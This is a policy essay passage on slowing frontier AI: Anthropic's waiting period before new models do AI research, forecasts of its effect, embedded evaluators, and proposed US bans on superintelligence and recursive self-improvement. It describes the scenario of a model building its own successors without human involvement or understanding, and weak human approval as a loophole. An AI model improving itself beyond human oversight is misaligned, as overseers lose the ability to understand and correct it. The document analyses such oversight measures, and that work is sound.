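Forlini objected that outsiders could not tell whether the new measures were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic answered that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), the position of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is that OpenAI will hold back from building larger systems when necessary, but that wider measures are needed to enforce safety standards on everyone.

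Voluntary commitments are also easy to revise. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### Waiting before a new model does AI research

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic adopted a narrower restriction as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The new model can still do other work, and older models can continue the research.

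Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to go further by imposing a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on any model with significantly greater capabilities. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei argues that AI improving AI ranges from mundane jobs, such as writing code that filters data, to a model building its own successor, which builds another, with no human involvement or understanding. Companies have given models the mundane jobs for years. The waiting period is meant to separate the two extremes without requiring anyone to classify every task.

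The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models arrive. If a company finishes a more capable model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of this research for about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait keeps it out for about 67%. With a 90-day wait, the company would always use the previous model for this research. If models came every 30 days, even a 14-day wait would cover almost half the time, so the rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up.

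Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty and assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
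|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates, using a model, that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. Other research continues during the postponement, while a waiting period applies again to each new model.

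Lifland welcomes the waiting periods but wants longer ones and limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. Häggström writes that "the inadequacy of this offer very nearly makes me speechless". If, as Häggström supposes, six more generations of models would be enough to reach a dangerous level, six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's plan for legislation from the opposite side, calling it "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

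Outsiders can't easily see which model did a particular piece of research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedded evaluators for this purpose. These are independent experts who have roughly an employee's access and check whether a company keeps its commitments, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Its own reports are no substitute. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points out that Amodei concedes the reports' limits in his essay, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Even evaluators may have trouble telling the public what they find, as when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October assessment.

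### Bans in law

A law could bind companies that would rather not make such promises. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would presumably check compliance. The bill has not become law. Sanders called for a ban again in a Senate speech in early December.

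The bill goes further than withholding code from a system, because it would stop developers from building the system at all. Banning precursors makes sense because a ban on superintelligence alone might apply only once it was too late to enforce. The same reasoning supports restricting a system while it is still weak. The drawback is that the definition of a precursor may cover systems already in use, which is the objection in Reason's headline.

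Casar has also called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement and described it as a priority for the next Congress. Of these measures, this ban is the closest to a legal version of the rule against a system touching its own code. Like the IDAIS red line, it would also cover successors.

The main difficulty is deciding what the ban should cover. A ban on every use of AI in making better AI would force the leading companies to stop much of their current work, including the filtering code that Amodei calls mundane. If the ban covered only systems that build their successors without human involvement, a company might comply by having a person approve each step, and that person might approve 93% of the requests.

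A national ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland sees the same rivalry as a reason to pause. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires, so slowing down at home cannot be enough. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing.
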